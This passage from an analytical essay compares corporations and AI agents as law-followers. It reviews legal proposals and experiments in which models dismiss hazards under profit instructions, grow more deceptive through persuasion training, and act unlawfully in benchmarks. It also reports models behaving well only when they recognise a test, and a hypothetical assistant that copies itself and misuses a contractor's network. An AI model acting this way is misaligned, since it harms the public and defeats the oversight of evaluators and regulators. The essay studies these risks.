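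A company that replaces its employees with obedient AI agents keeps its profit goal but loses the people who might have refused to break the law, quit or called a reporter. It could then obey the law less than past corporate behavior would lead us to expect.

### Differences in both directions

Some differences between companies and AI agents would make the agents more dangerous, and others would make them easier to control:

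| | Companies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No faster than their staff | Could act faster than people can respond |
| Copying a plan | Rivals have to notice it and learn it | Every copy of a model could use it at once |
| Refusing an order | Employees can refuse for reasons of their own | Depends on how developers train the agent |
| Punishment | Courts can fine the company and jail its managers | Courts can reach only the people and companies behind the agent, unless the law changes |
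| Attitude to law | Nobody designs an executive's character | Developers can try to train for obedience |
| Correcting a fault | Each company has to change its own habits | A developer can update every copy it runs |

A rough calculation suggests that copying, the difference that sounds most alarming, matters less than it seems to. The river plant's unregulated solvent, y, does 2,000 of damage a week. Suppose an AI adviser recommends it to 500 similar plants on the same day, and lawmakers take three years to ban it. The total damage is 156 million. If the plants' managers had instead discovered y at a steady pace over those three years, the damage would have been half as much.

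Instant copying therefore only doubles the harm from this loophole, and a sudden change at 500 plants might alert lawmakers sooner. The harm would be greater if AI systems found new loopholes faster than lawmakers could close old ones, because each ban would then move the plants to another solvent. A model sometimes did much the same in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

### Corporations as lawful by design

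Defenders of law-abiding AI think the most important difference between AI systems and corporations is that AI systems can be trained to obey, and they find a precedent for such training in corporate law. *Law-Following AI* cites the limits on corporate charters and directors' duty to watch for violations. It adds that courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, though they consider this an extreme remedy, and that some offenders can be barred from running companies. These rules are meant to shape what kind of organization a company is, as well as to punish it for violations. By analogy, O'Keefe and his coauthors want anyone deploying an AI agent in a high-stakes role to show first that the agent follows the law.

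Legal limits on corporations have not worked very well. Purdue Pharma stayed in business after pleading guilty twice, and lawsuits accusing directors of failing to oversee their companies rarely succeed. These limits also work through people, who can weigh the penalty for breaking the law, whereas developers would try to train an AI agent never to do so.

Requiring proof before deployment would probably leave regulators dependent on the developer's own tests, a problem also seen with OxyContin. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, adds that an agent may behave well only while someone is testing it, which she calls "performative compliance". She cites experiments in which capable models recognized an evaluation and adjusted their behavior to pass. Volkswagen's cars did much the same in the laboratory, but engineers had to write software to make them do it, while an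 AI agent could pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants monitoring after deployment, along with tests for whether an agent's obedience depends on the circumstances.

She also objects that O'Keefe and his coauthors give no technical reason to think obedience to law is easier to instill than any other value. Boeglin offers some reasons, namely that courts have decided an enormous number of cases that a model can learn from, and that lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is ethical. As evidence of this agreement, he cites a figure that appeals courts uphold more than 90% of federal trial courts' decisions, but this overstates the agreement because appeals courts often defer to the trial judge. His reasons also concern how easily a model could learn what the law requires, while Hernandez Delgado's main worry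 is whether it would act on that knowledge.

### Corporations for AI agents to run

Another proposal would not require AI agents to care about the law. *How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts with the difficulty of working out which AI did what. In its opening story, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because one of these agents has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

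The article proposes a remedy called the A-corp, a company that people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its acts would count legally only if they carried its secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace each one to the A-corp and its owners. A managing agent would control the certificate and could give other agents limited permission to use it.

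The legal incentive comes from the A-corp's assets. An AI agent needs computing power and money whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. If the A-corp injures someone, it pays damages and has less left to spend on the agent's goals. The managing agent therefore has a reason to take precautions and to keep the certificate away from agents it can't trust. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and disappear.

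This is Becker's model of crime applied to software, and it has the same weaknesses. An A-corp can't pay more in damages than it owns, so one with few assets could still profit from a harmful shortcut. Under the article's plan, its owners could also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but such cases may be rare if the agents act on their own. The A-corp also has no reason to avoid harm that nobody can sue over, so it would switch to solvent y as readily as the river plant did.

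Regulators could partly fix the problem of AI agents having few assets by requiring a deposit before an agent starts work. Hernandez Delgado shows that European law already has suitable legal forms. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and assets, and courts can hold them liable. They can't operate until the securities regulator approves them. A similar "fund" for an AI agent could hold a reserve to pay fines, and a regulator could suspend the agent's access to computing power if the agent kept trying to break the law.

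### The letter and the spirit of the law

An agent that obeyed every word of the law could still use the second solvent, so some supporters want agents to respect a law's purpose too. Hernandez Delgado thinks supporters face a problem either way, because an agent that follows only the wording will tend to find the nearest plan that satisfies it and defeats the purpose, while one that follows the purpose has to work out what each rule is for. She argues that working this out "collapses back into value alignment", the problem of deciding which values an AI system should have.

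That would remove one of the proposal's main attractions. *Law-Following AI* recommends law partly because elected legislatures make it, whereas a few developers choose the values of their products. It cites the anger in 2024 when Google's image generator, which Google had adjusted to show more diversity, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse.

Hernandez Delgado's argument is too quick in easy cases. The plant's manager doesn't need a theory of justice to see that a cap on one solvent exists to protect the river, and that switching to a more harmful substitute defeats that purpose. Judges often interpret statutes by their purpose, which they work out from the text, the legislative record and earlier rulings. This leaves them less freedom than they would have if they asked what would be best.

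But laws often have several purposes. The lawmakers who capped x may also have wanted to keep the plant open, and they may have left y alone deliberately, as Congress did with existing chemicals in 1976. An agent that refused to use y would then be overruling a political compromise. Deciding how much weight the agent should give to protecting the river and how much to the compromise is a choice of values, though a smaller one than writing a moral code from scratch. Kolt and colleagues treat reading a law by its text and reading it by its purpose as options for developers. They note that some purposive theories draw on principles such as justice and fairness, and they don't think AI systems can yet do the reasoning this requires.

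The dilemma is less of a problem for Boeglin because he never promised to exclude non-legal values. He rejects the legal scholar Bryan Casey's prediction that companies will build robots to minimize liability and ignore morality. He thinks legal reasoning already depends on non-legal values and that developers can add their own ethical commitments.

Boeglin's answer to a different objection is more worrying. American law contains hundreds of thousands of provisions, and nobody can obey them all. He suggests that an agent could focus on avoiding serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that governments regularly enforce. This is sensible for trivial rules, but an agent that obeys only well-enforced laws would often behave like the amoral calculator it was supposed to replace. At DuPont in 1984, such an agent might have ignored the duty to report the company's tap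 water results, since the government didn't penalize DuPont until 2005, and then only lightly.

### Models with a profit goal

Experiments can test part of the analogy directly by giving an AI system a business goal. For *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So of MIT had eight language models work as financial assistants for an imaginary maker of cleaning products. Each model read one of three documents:

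- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters.
- Near-misses were several times as common on the third shift as on the others.
- An eye-irritation test of a bathroom cleaner had come out exactly on the border between two hazard categories.

In every document, an expert inside the company offered a reassuring explanation.

In the main comparison, some models got an extra paragraph that made maximizing profitability their primary objective and warned against both false alarms and missing real risks. A third version listed the costs of each kind of error. With 50 repetitions of every combination, there were 3,600 trials.

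The models recommended alerting the board 74.4% of the time without the paragraph, 60.5% with it, and 66.0% when it listed the costs. More than 99% of their written reasoning acknowledged the danger, but the share that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. In a smaller follow-up without the warning about false alarms, even a phrase like "sound business judgment" made models more permissive.

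The effect varied widely between models. Two became more likely to dismiss a concern, by more than 15 percentage points, while models from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic hardly changed. In a preliminary test, the effect on the most susceptible model shrank from about 20 points to 3 when that model reasoned at greater length. This is mild evidence against the fear that more capable systems will be better at rationalizing, but the test had only ten trials per condition.

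No model in the study had to choose between profit and the law. The signals were ambiguous, and the expert may have been right. When hazards were clear, every model raised the alarm regardless of its instructions. The results apply best to conduct whose legality is unclear, where an agent must first judge how serious the problem is. DuPont's executives had to make such a judgment about PFOA in 1984.

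Profit can also shape a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and another model, playing 20 customers, voters or users, chose between them. They then trained the model that wrote the versions on the winning one. Another model checked the results for falsehoods and other harmful content.

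Training made the models more persuasive and, in most cases, less honest. One model's posts won 57.5% of contests against posts from its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and behavior. In the exception, disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. The 14% reflects a rise of only 0.3 percentage points, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. The gain in persuasiveness seems real, because people who compared pitches from before and after training preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

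Nobody told these models to deceive, but false pitches sometimes won, and training reinforced whatever won. Mortgage lenders before 2008 were under similar pressure. But customers in El and Zou's simulation could never discover a lie and demand their money back, and there was no regulator. The experiment therefore shows what competition can select for without enforcement, a harsher setting than most companies face. It also mixes lawful and unlawful conduct, since populist rhetoric is legal and false claims about a product often aren't.

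### Tests of legal compliance

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents obey the law when nobody gives them a profit goal. It placed seven models in fictional European organizations and gave them harmless-sounding requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The team wrote 60 requests, covering data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct, and expanded them into 600.

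The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of runs, and the worst did so in 38.1%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini the text of the relevant laws and told it to comply, the results barely changed. This counts against the idea that an agent will obey the rules once it can read them, but the test has serious limits. It scored only the agent's first response, and in the worst category only about 30% of runs used the necessary tool, so the team had to discard the rest. It also had no human comparison, and an untrained clerk might have broken some of the same rules.

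In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) compared agents with people. They asked 11 models to choose pictures for a commercial website, for merchandise such as T-shirts, or for a presentation to investors. Half the pictures were copyrighted stock photographs, and half were similar National Park Service pictures that anyone may use. The agents could reliably tell them apart only by opening each file's description. A lawful picture that suited the task was always available.

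Agents still chose copyrighted pictures, and with neutral instructions they did so about as often as people without legal training. When both groups were told to respect copyright, agents broke the rule substantially more often than people did. Open-weight models also complied less when the user was in a hurry or told them not to worry about licenses.

The agents had almost nothing to lose by choosing the lawful picture, so their failures look more like an incompetent organization's than a calculating one's. Developers may be able to train that carelessness away. Newer models have also surpassed those used in both tests. Hui and colleagues covered only one area of American law and left out situations where a court might excuse the copying.

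*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) proposes a test closer to the corporate cases. The test turns regulations into tasks where compliance conflicts directly with success, and checks each step of the agent's work as well as the outcome. This could help separate law-following agents from henchmen. It could not detect lawful harm, because an agent that complied perfectly and then switched to the second solvent would get a perfect score.
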